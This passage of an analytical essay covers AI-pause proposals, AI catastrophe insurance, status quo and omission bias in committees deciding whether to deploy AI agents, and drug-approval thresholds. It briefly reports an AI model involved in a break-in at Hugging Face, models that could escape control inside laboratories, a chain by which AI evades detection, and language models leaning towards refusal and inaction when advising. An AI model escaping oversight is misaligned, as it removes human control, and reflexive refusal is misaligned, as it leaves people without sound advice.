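Gan describes the figures as "a conditional scenario built from risk judgments". The 75 per cent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that figure to 40 per cent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months of development. The fall to 51 per cent therefore follows from those judgments and is not independent evidence that safety research works that well. Even a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe would be far too high for almost any regulator to accept.

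### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait, which is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever better successors faster than people can check them. Amodei still considers a complete pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

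Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is evidence that a delay can produce useful work, though the number alone isn't enough to tell how many of the issues were serious.

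*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time each measure would gain. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay it by about four weeks. The six-week postponement of training, with other research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which also supplied Gan's risk figures, so the two sets of numbers aren't independent.

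Bostrom's reasoning gives a rough test of the longer wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, 18 to 26 million people, or 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the world's population, would die during a delay of 3.5 to 5 months. Even if AI would have saved all of them, the expected lives saved by waiting would match those lost if the delay reduced the chance that everyone dies by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent needs the delay to remove at most about a thirtieth of it. If they put it at 0.1 per cent, even removing the risk entirely wouldn't save enough lives to justify the delay on this measure.

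In September, Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Daniel Castro argues in Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* that such numbers have no empirical basis. He says extinction would require a long chain of events, in which an AI becomes far more capable, acquires harmful goals, gains resources, escapes detection and overcomes every remaining barrier. Researchers have shown only parts of this chain in controlled settings. He compares the fear of extinction to earlier fears about self-replicating nanomachines and black holes from the Large Hadron Collider.

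Castro is right that nobody can derive the 10 per cent from data, but nobody can derive 0.1 per cent from data either. The collider is also a weak comparison. Physicists knew that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, but AI developers have no such natural experiment.

His stronger argument is that more capable AI would give researchers better tools for testing safeguards and finding security flaws. This counts against a freeze on all AI development, but less against Amodei's waiting period, which would stop companies from using a new model to increase capabilities but still let them use it for safety research. The two kinds of research are hard to tell apart, though, since work on safety can also make models more capable.

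David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of the rules but makers of small custom models can't. This is a reasonable objection to mandatory audits and resident evaluators if the law applies them to everyone. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would restrict only companies with a new model at the frontier. A law could address much of the objection by exempting small models, although safety advocates warn that people can strip the safeguards from those too.

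Conflicts of interest are still a good reason not to let a leading company choose the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Other critics think the plan does far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China.

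Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether holding models back is enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some favour keeping future models for internal use, and others want to stop training them. The sources are anonymous and describe fears rather than measurements, but people close to the work have seen test results that outsiders haven't.

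An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. Withholding a model from the public may therefore give up most of its benefits while leaving much of the danger. This is also a problem for Bostrom's preferred strategy of developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because the pause comes too late if a model can escape control inside the laboratory.

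### Pricing disasters that have not happened

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing a method from terrorism insurance, since nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Each year, the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider at about the same time. In an earlier study of an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

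The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and more than 90 per cent of the relevant insurers respond. For AI, officials might describe a scenario in which an agent shuts down a payment system or helps someone make a biological weapon. Writing such a detailed scenario can also reveal a safeguard worth adding, even if the loss estimates are poor.

The terrorism exercise estimates what an event would cost, but not how likely it is. An operator can still use the cost to work out how safe an agent has to be. If an agent brings $100 million of benefits a year and its worst plausible failure would cost $240 billion, the break-even probability of that failure is 1 in 2,400 a year. The operator can then ask whether any available evidence could show that the agent is that safe.

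*Dark Speculation* also has underwriters estimate probabilities. Carpenter and his coauthors want this done by people other than the scenario writers, so that nobody judges the likelihood of their own frightening story. They expect this to calm exaggerated fears as well as expose neglected dangers. It might, but underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against, and a precise figure from an insurer could look more reliable than it is. Underwriters also can't estimate the probability of a disaster that the scenario writers fail to imagine.

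Making developers pay for the risks they create can also encourage caution. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive regular payments but lose money if a specified disaster occurs. A developer with poor safety practices would pay investors more. Someone would have to inspect those practices, and cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. That market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and insurers still never built a way to check that customers were reducing their risks.

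Insurance also has an upper limit. Trout (2024) suggests that the government should cover AI disasters and charge developers according to the risk they create, but notes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe. These charges can therefore help with a collapsed power grid or a failed payment system, but not with human extinction, since nobody would be left to compensate.

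## Checking the decision for status quo bias

A committee can do all of these calculations and still choose an option mainly because it is what the organisation already does. Psychologists call this status quo bias. There can be good reasons to prefer the present state, since change can be costly or risky. The preference is a bias only when it has no such reason behind it, so the committee needs a way to tell the two apart.

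### Experiments on keeping things as they are

In the founding experiments on status quo bias, Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions (*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, 1988). One question asked them to divide a road-safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. When it offered four splits without describing any as the existing budget, 18 per cent of students chose to spend 70 per cent of the money on cars. When it described that split as the existing budget, 52 per cent chose it. When it described a different split as the existing budget, 16 per cent chose to spend 70 per cent on cars.

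Pooling the answers to six such questions gave a formula. If a share N of people choose an option in a neutral comparison, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83N when it is an alternative to the status quo. Two equally popular options would split 59 to 41 in favour of the existing one. In a committee that behaved like the students, if 60 per cent of members would pick an agent in a neutral comparison, only about 50 per cent would vote for it as a change from present practice.

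The students had no money at stake, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real choices. Harvard employees could change their health plan every year, yet only about 3 per cent did. In 1986, among staff aged 52 to 61, half of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established plan, compared with a quarter of recent joiners. Some of the earlier enrollees may have had a good reason to stay, since that plan let them keep their own doctor. It is harder to argue that university staff had a good reason to leave their pension contributions unchanged. They could divide the contributions between bonds and shares as they liked, and changing the split was free, but 72 per cent had never done it.

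Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. The bias appeared clearly in three of the questions and was strongest for the safety budget. It largely disappeared when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. They suggest that this is because changing a colour is free and has a certain result, whereas in the other cases people could imagine drawbacks that the question didn't mention. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be ordinary caution, so a hospital should ask its committee what drawbacks it has in mind.

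### The vaccination experiments and their critics

The best-known evidence of omission bias comes from Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*. They asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill, and people gave the highest risk of death from the vaccine that they would accept. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any risk below 10 in 10,000. According to Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, most people gave a figure well below 9 in 10,000. Among these reluctant people the average was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all.

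Two variations are relevant to agents. In the first, people became even more reluctant to vaccinate when they heard that the vaccine endangered only a particular group of children, although the overall risk was the same and no test could show who belonged to the group. A committee may react the same way on hearing that an agent fails "in certain patients". In the second, reluctance fell sharply when people heard that the children who would die from the vaccine were the same ones the flu would have killed.

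Omission bias and status quo bias usually favor the same choice, because keeping things as they are rarely requires action. They conflict if a supplier switches an agent on by default and the hospital has to opt out. In earlier experiments that Baron and Ritov review, people who had to act to keep the status quo tended to give it up. A hospital that would never have chosen to deploy an agent might therefore accept one that a software update switches on.

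The vaccination findings have been controversial. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) gave a simpler choice to 103 students and 192 other adults. When the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. They argue that the way earlier studies asked the question made reluctance to vaccinate look more common than it was. In their data, people chose the option they expected to regret less if it turned out badly, and for some that meant vaccinating.

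In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) replied with new experiments in which they again found omission bias. They also found people with the opposite bias, towards action, and argued that omission bias deserves attention even if only a substantial minority has it. This claim is weaker than the original, but it still matters for a committee in which a few reluctant members can block a decision.

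A later summary of 21 samples, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), found an average effect of a little under half a standard deviation, with a wide margin of error and some sign that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. People may therefore keep an agent out more because they expect blame than because they believe inaction is better for patients. Similarly, *When taking action means accepting responsibility* found that parents' omission bias was linked to reluctance to vaccinate because they expected to be more to blame for side effects.

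### The reversal test

None of these experiments can show whether a particular committee is biased. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to check. They were writing about people who oppose safe methods of raising human intelligence, but the test works for anything that can go up or down:

1. Someone proposes to change a quantity, and the committee thinks the result would be worse.
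2. The committee considers changing the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If it thinks that would be worse too, it has to explain why the present level happens to be the best one.
4. If it can't, it has reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that a quantity can take many values, and few of them are likely to be better than all the nearby values. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

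Suppose a hospital's software already approves a fifth of repeat prescriptions without a pharmacist, and the committee refuses to raise this to two-fifths. The committee can test for status quo bias by asking whether its members would prefer a tenth. Those who would prefer a tenth pass the test, because they think the hospital already automates too much. If nobody wants a change in either direction, the committee has to explain why a fifth is the right share. A good explanation would be that this fifth consists of simple renewals, such as contraceptives for healthy adults, and that all the other prescriptions need a blood test.

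The reversal test is less useful for a hospital that has no agent, because it can't reduce its use of agents any further. The test is also less decisive when the proposed change is large, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a good stopping point. A committee can reasonably refuse to go from automating none of its work to automating four-fifths of it, but it still has to explain why it won't try automating a twentieth.

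### If the agent were already running

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test avoids the first of these problems. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to cause everyone slight brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the chemical is disappearing, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would poison the water to prevent this. If the higher level is good at that point, it is hard to see why the therapy would have been bad if there had never been a chemical.

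The same steps work for the prescription agent, which would cut the number of patients harmed each year from 60 to 35:

1. Two pharmacists leave and the hospital can't replace them, so the number harmed is about to rise from 60 to 85. The agent would bring it back to 60. Should the hospital deploy it?
2. Two years later the hospital fills both posts. If the agent stays on, the number falls to 35. Should the hospital switch it off and go back to 60?

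Anyone who would deploy the agent in the first case and keep it in the second has a strong reason to deploy it today.

Bostrom and Ord argue that this version already accounts for transition costs and risks, because people weigh them when they decide whether to undo the change. That argument is less convincing for an agent. After two years the hospital would have a live record, which is much better evidence than a test on old cases. Its pharmacists would also be out of practice, so switching the agent off would be harder than never having started. A committee could therefore consistently refuse the agent today and decline to switch it off later.

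The question therefore needs two conditions. If the agent were already running, **with only the evidence we have now and with staff who could take over tomorrow**, would we switch it off? A committee that would still leave it running should be able to explain why it won't switch it on.

### Answers that defeat the charge

The disruption of switching can be a good reason to keep the status quo. Bostrom and Ord note that the United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to change. But a one-time disruption has to be weighed against a benefit that recurs every year. If confusion during the changeover would harm 10 extra patients and the agent would then spare 25 a year, the hospital would have prevented more harm than it caused after about five months. Disruption is therefore a good reason not to deploy the agent only if the changeover would be very harmful or the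 agent won't be in use for long.

Risk is another good answer, provided the committee compares both sides. The company with the agent for the electricity grid can point to a possible collapse that outweighs the yearly benefit. Uncertainty alone ("we don't know what might happen") doesn't favour the status quo, because results can be better than expected as well as worse.

The present arrangement may also have adapted to its purpose. Bostrom and Ord accept that the size of the human heart is probably about right, because evolution would have removed much worse sizes. They add that this argument holds only if conditions haven't changed and evolution selected for what people want. A hospital's rule that two people must check every dose of a blood thinner may have survived because it followed several accidents, but a rule that renewals take three days may have survived because nobody was measuring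 the harm from waiting.

Promises are a different kind of reason to keep the status quo, and Bostrom and Ord mostly set such duties aside to concentrate on consequences. If the hospital has told patients that a pharmacist checks every order, it would be wrong to replace the pharmacist secretly, even if fewer patients came to harm. The hospital therefore has reason to tell patients, offer them a choice and perhaps wait for an agreement with staff to expire, but rarely to rule out the change permanently, because it can stop making the promise.

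### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers would say that psychologists have misdescribed omission bias, because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it. A surgeon may not kill one healthy person to provide organs for five dying patients, although five deaths are worse than one. If these philosophers are right, someone who will cause harm only to prevent a greater harm isn't making an error. An institution also has a special responsibility for what its own staff and machines do, which it doesn't have for every harm it could have prevented.

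This argument is serious, but it applies to fewer deployments than it might seem. When a pharmacist approves a wrong dose, the hospital harms the patient just as directly as when its agent does. Both options can do harm directly, so the hospital should prefer the one that harms fewer people. The distinction would matter more to the hospital group with the abnormal test results. Its staff cause harm by missing results, while an agent might book an invasive test for a patient who was in no danger.

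A committee that holds this view can say how much extra weight it gives to harm done. The reluctant people in the vaccination experiment accepted a vaccine risk about half as large as the risk from the disease, so they treated one death from the vaccine as equal to two from flu. At that weight, the group's agent would have to cause fewer than 15 new harms for every 30 it prevents, instead of fewer than 30. By the rule of three, the group would need about 20,000 clean cases to show this, instead of 10,000. Someone who applied the double weight to the prescription agent should still accept it, because its 15 new errors would count as 30, fewer than the 40 it prevents. They would need a weight above about 2.7 to refuse it.

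The distinction is most persuasive when the agent's benefit is small and the harm falls on people who would otherwise have been safe and who never agreed to the risk. A delivery company whose robots make its drivers safer but endanger pedestrians can't decide whether to use them simply by adding up the injuries. The distinction is much less persuasive when the agent lowers the risk for everyone it affects. Nobody knows in advance which patients the agent will harm, and each patient has good reason to prefer the lower risk.

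The moral distinction between causing harm and allowing it also gives a regulator less reason to forbid an agent than it gives a hospital to decline one. The hospital only chooses not to use the agent, but the regulator stops hospitals and patients who want it, much as someone who holds back a rescuer does more than fail to help. If the regulator permits the agent, any harm comes from the developer or hospital, and the regulator has only allowed it. The distinction could therefore count against a ban.

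A regulator can reply that approving a product does more than permit it, because people trust approved products. It also has a duty to protect people who can't refuse the risk, such as other road users. Both points are reasons to check agents carefully and to ban some of them, but refusing approval is still a decision the regulator makes.

### Demanding more of machines

People may also hold machines to a stricter standard than the humans they replace. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies that surveyed 4,566 people about driverless cars. It found that people would avoid the cars unless they met extremely high, and perhaps unrealistic, safety standards. The paper attributes this to two biases that proved hard to overcome, which are algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on automated decisions) and most people's belief that they drive better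 than average. A driver who believes she is 30 per cent safer than average would think a car that is 20 per cent safer than average is less safe than her own driving.

Those answers predate most of the record of Waymo's robotaxis, so they are a poor guide to what the public would accept today. They also reflect good sense as well as bias, since a careful, sober driver is right to want a car that is safer than the average human driver by some margin. Pharmacists may likewise compare the agent with what they believe their own error rates to be, and testing the pharmacists on old requests would show their actual rates.

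A stricter limit is justified for faults that one agent can repeat thousands of times overnight, since no pharmacist could do that. For ordinary errors, a stricter limit means that more patients are harmed while the hospital waits for the agent to meet it. Suppose the committee insists that the agent harm no more than a tenth as many patients as staff do, which means 6 a year instead of 60. If the agent would harm 35 a year at first, and that number falls by 5 each year without deployment, the hospital waits six years. Over that time, staff harm 225 more patients than the agent would have.

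### When a language model advises on the decision

Committees increasingly ask an AI model to summarise the arguments or recommend a decision, but the model can also be biased. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models and a representative US sample of 285 people. In the moral dilemmas, the models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than people's did.

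A second study, with 490 people, found the same. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could change the advice even when the physical action was the same. People did not have this tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models still had both biases in more everyday dilemmas, while people had neither.

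These models are now old, and none of the dilemmas was about buying software, so the size of the bias in a current model is unknown. The hospital can easily check for it by asking "Should we deploy the agent?" in one conversation and "Should we keep renewals with our staff?" in another. If the model answers "no" to both, its advice is unusable. The hospital should then repeat the question with the agent described as already running. Running many variations is practical. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) generated 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and gave them to 20 models.

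### Biases that favour deployment

The reversal tests put the burden of explanation on people who resist change, so they can't detect a bias towards change. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents could accuse them of favouring the new. *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) provides some evidence that people can lean this way. In an experiment about production processes, people thought better of managers who changed the process than of those who left it alone, unless they knew that leaving it alone would have worked out better. Managers who want to look modern may expect the same approval for buying an agent.

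A committee can check whether it favors an agent for its novelty by describing the agent's results as if they came from something dull. In an earlier example, 32 patients a year were still harmed with ordinary interaction-checking software, and 35 with the agent. If the committee still prefers the agent, it should explain what benefit justifies three more injured patients a year.

Fear of being left behind is a form of anticipated regret, which Connolly and Reb found could push people towards action as well as away from it. The hospital can counter this fear by asking what patients would lose, beyond the year's benefit it has already counted, if it adopted the agent a year later than its neighbours. Adoption by other hospitals is weak evidence that the agent works, especially if they are copying one another.

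Money already spent can distort the decision too. Suppose a hospital has paid $400,000 for a pilot. The results suggest that the agent would spare 2 patients a year from harm and cost $300,000 a year to run. For the same amount, the hospital could hire two pharmacists who would spare 10. Managers may feel that hiring the pharmacists would waste the pilot, but the hospital can't recover the $400,000 either way. They can ask what they would do if another hospital had paid for the pilot and sent them the results.

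Once an agent is running, status quo bias favours keeping it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to lease aircraft for an airline for two years, with no charge for changing the fleet in between. In one version, 62 per cent of students who began with a poor economic forecast leased a large fleet, compared with 79 per cent of those who faced a poor forecast after first planning for a good year. Only two of the four versions found a significant effect, so the evidence is weaker than for the budget question. Still, a hospital that adopted an agent on a good forecast should expect some reluctance to drop it if results get worse.

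### A checklist for both directions

The committee should write its answers down before it votes, and again whenever it reviews an agent that is already in use.

1. **Hide the labels.** Give someone outside the committee the expected harms, benefits and costs of each option without saying which one is current or which uses AI. Which would they choose?
2. **Swap the starting point.** If the agent were already running, with today's evidence and staff ready to take over, would we switch it off? If it is already running, would we adopt it now on its actual record?
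3. **Name the obstacle.** If the answer changes with the starting point, is the reason a transition cost, a risk or a promise? How large is it, and when will it end?
4. **State the weight.** How many prevented harms would justify one harm that the agent causes? Are we counting our own staff's errors as harm we do?
5. **Apply one standard.** Would we require the same error rate from a new employee or an ordinary piece of software? Would we be as impressed if either of them had produced the agent's results?
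6. **Forget the money spent and the neighbours.** Would we make the same choice if someone else had paid for the pilot and no other organisation had an agent?

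## What drug approval shows about setting the threshold

A committee that passes these checks still has to decide how much evidence it needs before it deploys an agent. Drug regulators have faced the same question for decades, and researchers have studied the trade-off between mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals more closely there than in almost any other field. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to test the drug on patients, and the test has a known chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. Countries also tightened their rules at different times, so economists can compare the results.

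### Thalidomide and the 1962 rules

Under a 1938 law, American companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency didn't reject the application within 60 days, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, used this law to keep the sedative thalidomide off the market because she thought its maker had not tested it adequately. In countries that allowed the drug, thousands of babies were born with severe deformities after their mothers took it early in pregnancy.

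Thalidomide still reached patients in the United States, because companies could give doctors unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten babies were born with deformities.

In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked and to get the FDA's permission before testing it on people. It also ended automatic approval after 60 days. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for one in 1968.

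The 1962 law restricted the uncontrolled research use that led to the ten American thalidomide cases. Critics say the new rules would not have stopped thalidomide, and that may be true of the decision to approve the drug. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who argue that the usual laboratory rodents would not have revealed the danger and that a trial of normal size might have missed it.

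### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Far fewer new drugs appeared after 1962. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas count 233 drugs with new active ingredients introduced in the United States from 1957 to 1961 and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much of this fall the law had caused. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted a model that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier demand for medicines. He then used the model to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared under the old rules, and attributed the whole gap between that estimate and the actual number to the law.

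To estimate the law's benefit, Peltzman compared demand for new drugs soon after their launch with demand four years later. If doctors had been buying useless drugs, demand should have fallen as they learned that the drugs didn't work. It barely fell, so he concluded that ineffective drugs had wasted little money. Seidman reports that Peltzman put the benefit at about $100 million a year and the costs at $300 million to $400 million for lost drugs and information, plus about $50 million for weaker competition. That leaves a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, where Peltzman taught, likens the loss to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all prescriptions.

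The main criticism is that Peltzman blamed the law for all of the fall in new drugs that his model couldn't explain. Researchers may also have been running out of easy discoveries, better science was making safety tests more expensive, and thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors. One economist told Congress that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

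Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes by using Britain as a baseline. British companies faced the same scientific problems and the same fear after thalidomide, but Britain didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. From 1960–61 to the late 1960s, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. After more detailed adjustments, they concluded that American regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase.

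So the law probably reduced the supply of new drugs, but by less than Peltzman thought. The British comparison also has weaknesses. It includes only two years of British data from before 1962, and it may understate the effect of the American rules because Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and British companies also sold drugs in America.

Peltzman's estimate of the benefit is also questionable. Seidman points out that doctors learn little about a drug from their own patients without large controlled experiments. If so, steady demand doesn't prove that a drug works. Peltzman had better evidence from panels of medical experts, whose ratings suggested that fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. His comparison of rare disasters with delayed cures was much more speculative, since nobody knew how many of either to expect.

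In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) argues that the baseline should also include the untested remedies people use while they wait for an approved drug. The Becker Friedman Institute reports his estimate that a half-year delay to COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars. Few delays cost that much, because most products can't help reopen an economy.

### A different threshold for each disease

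Peltzman studied the rules as a whole. More recent research is about how strong the evidence for a particular drug should be. Even if a drug does nothing, the patients who take it in a trial will sometimes do better by chance than those who don't. Regulators usually ask for a result so strong that a useless drug would produce it no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. This significance threshold is the same whether the drug treats a fatal cancer or a mild rash.

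Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what the threshold would be if the aim were to do the least expected harm to patients. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Set the harm of approving a useless drug.** They use 0.07 per patient, the average severity of the side effects of medical treatment, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death.
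2. **Set the harm of rejecting a drug that works.** They use the severity of the disease, which is deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by deaths plus the number of people who have the disease.
3. **Set the chance that the drug works before the trial.** They assume 50 per cent.
4. **Find the trial size and threshold that minimise expected harm.**

Apart from the harm that occurs during the trial itself, the expected harm per patient is:

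**Chance the drug is useless × chance it passes × 0.07 + chance it works × chance it fails × severity**

A looser approval threshold increases the harm from approving bad drugs and reduces the harm from rejecting good ones. The best threshold is the point where loosening it further would add as much harm as it removed.

| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial | Lowest chance of working that justifies approval |
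|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 | 21% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 | 58% |

The last column follows from their costs. It is a break-even probability like the hospital group's and equals 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + severity). If a drug for pancreatic cancer has a 9 per cent chance of working once the trial results are in, approving it and rejecting it have the same expected harm. The journal version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges instead of single figures, with 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

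The study doesn't show that the FDA is too cautious in general, though people who quote only the pancreatic figure may conclude that it does. Of the 25 diseases in the 2015 version, 20 have a best threshold above 2.5 per cent and five have one below. Those five account for about three-quarters of all the cases because they include diabetes and chronic lung disease, which are very common. The study also covers only leading causes of death, so it leaves out the many milder conditions for which the best threshold would tend to be strict.

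A conventional trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effective drug would need 1,345 patients in each half. Montazerhodjat and Lo find that the best trial is larger than that for 22 of the 25 diseases, because missing a good drug does so much harm. Their study therefore doesn't show that trials are usually too large. They criticize the use of one threshold for every disease.

### Asking patients about the trade-off

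*Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) replaced the disease statistics with patients' own preferences, using a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices with different benefits and risks. Its main example was a device that would give patients an extra year of life with marked physical limits. It would also raise the rate of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the rate of complications by 10 points.

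The best threshold was 3.2 per cent, close to the usual 2.5, but it depended heavily on the device's benefit and the patients' attitudes to risk. If the benefit were 0.9 years instead of one, the threshold would fall to 2.0 per cent, and if it were 0.7 years, the device would not be worth testing. For patients with a high tolerance for risk, the best threshold was 9.4 per cent. Risk-averse patients would have rejected the device without a trial, even if it worked as hoped. A threshold based on an average of the two groups could therefore suit neither.

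Device manufacturers and the FDA helped fund this study. Lo, who co-authored all three threshold studies, reports personal investments in private biotechnology companies. The assumptions are worth checking, and the calculations are open enough for others to do so.

### How far the thresholds depend on the assumptions

The most generous assumption in the 2015 study is that rejecting a good drug does as much harm as the entire disease, when few drugs remove a disease entirely. If a drug for pancreatic cancer removed only a tenth of the harm, the best threshold for a trial of the same size would fall from 27.9 per cent to about 8 per cent. If instead the drug's side effects were twice as bad as the average treatment's, the threshold would be about 20 per cent. Both are well above 2.5 per cent, so there is still a case for a looser threshold, but not for 27.9 per cent specifically.

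The starting probability matters just as much. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if the chance of a pancreatic cancer drug working were 60 per cent instead of 50, the best threshold would rise to 51.2 per cent, partly because the best trial would be smaller. At a 10 per cent chance, the threshold would be about 9 per cent with the original trial size. A company therefore needs much less evidence if it can persuade the regulator to start from an optimistic figure.

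A looser threshold also makes approval weaker evidence that a drug works. Suppose half of the drugs that enter trials work. With a threshold of 2.5 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works, about 3 per cent of approved drugs would be ineffective, compared with 22 per cent under the pancreatic cancer threshold and trial. If only a tenth of the drugs that enter trials work, the shares rise to 20 and 72 per cent. A dying patient might still prefer the looser rule, but doctors would have a harder time choosing between approved drugs.

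The new threshold would also change which drugs companies test. At 27.9 per cent, a company that tested four useless drugs would have a 73 per cent chance of getting at least one approved, compared with about 10 per cent under the usual rule. This would encourage companies to test weak candidates, so the share of drugs that work would fall and the threshold would no longer be right. Cheaper approval could also bring companies back to diseases they had neglected, which was the benefit Peltzman thought the 1962 law had destroyed. The studies assume a fixed supply of drugs, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

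Chaudhuri and colleagues also simplify what the FDA does by assuming that statistical significance alone decides approval. They acknowledge that regulators also consider the severity of the disease and the lack of alternatives, and give the example of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that the FDA approved in 2016 despite disputed evidence. The real threshold is therefore already looser than 2.5 per cent for some severe diseases, though nobody states by how much.

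### What accelerated approval has gained and cost

Since 1992 the FDA has had a formal way to accept weaker evidence for drugs that treat serious diseases. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug on evidence that it improves an early sign, such as tumour size, that is likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

The leukaemia drug imatinib shows what patients can gain from early approval. The FDA approved it in 2001 because it removed cancerous cells from patients' blood and bone marrow, before anyone had shown that it extended their lives. Later results confirmed a large benefit, and patients who might have died waiting for those results had been able to take the drug.

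Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows the risk of accelerated approval, which the FDA gave it in 2011. In 2019 a larger trial found that it neither reduced premature births nor improved babies' health, but the manufacturer contested its removal and the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023. For 12 years, pregnant women could receive weekly injections that had side effects and no proven benefit.

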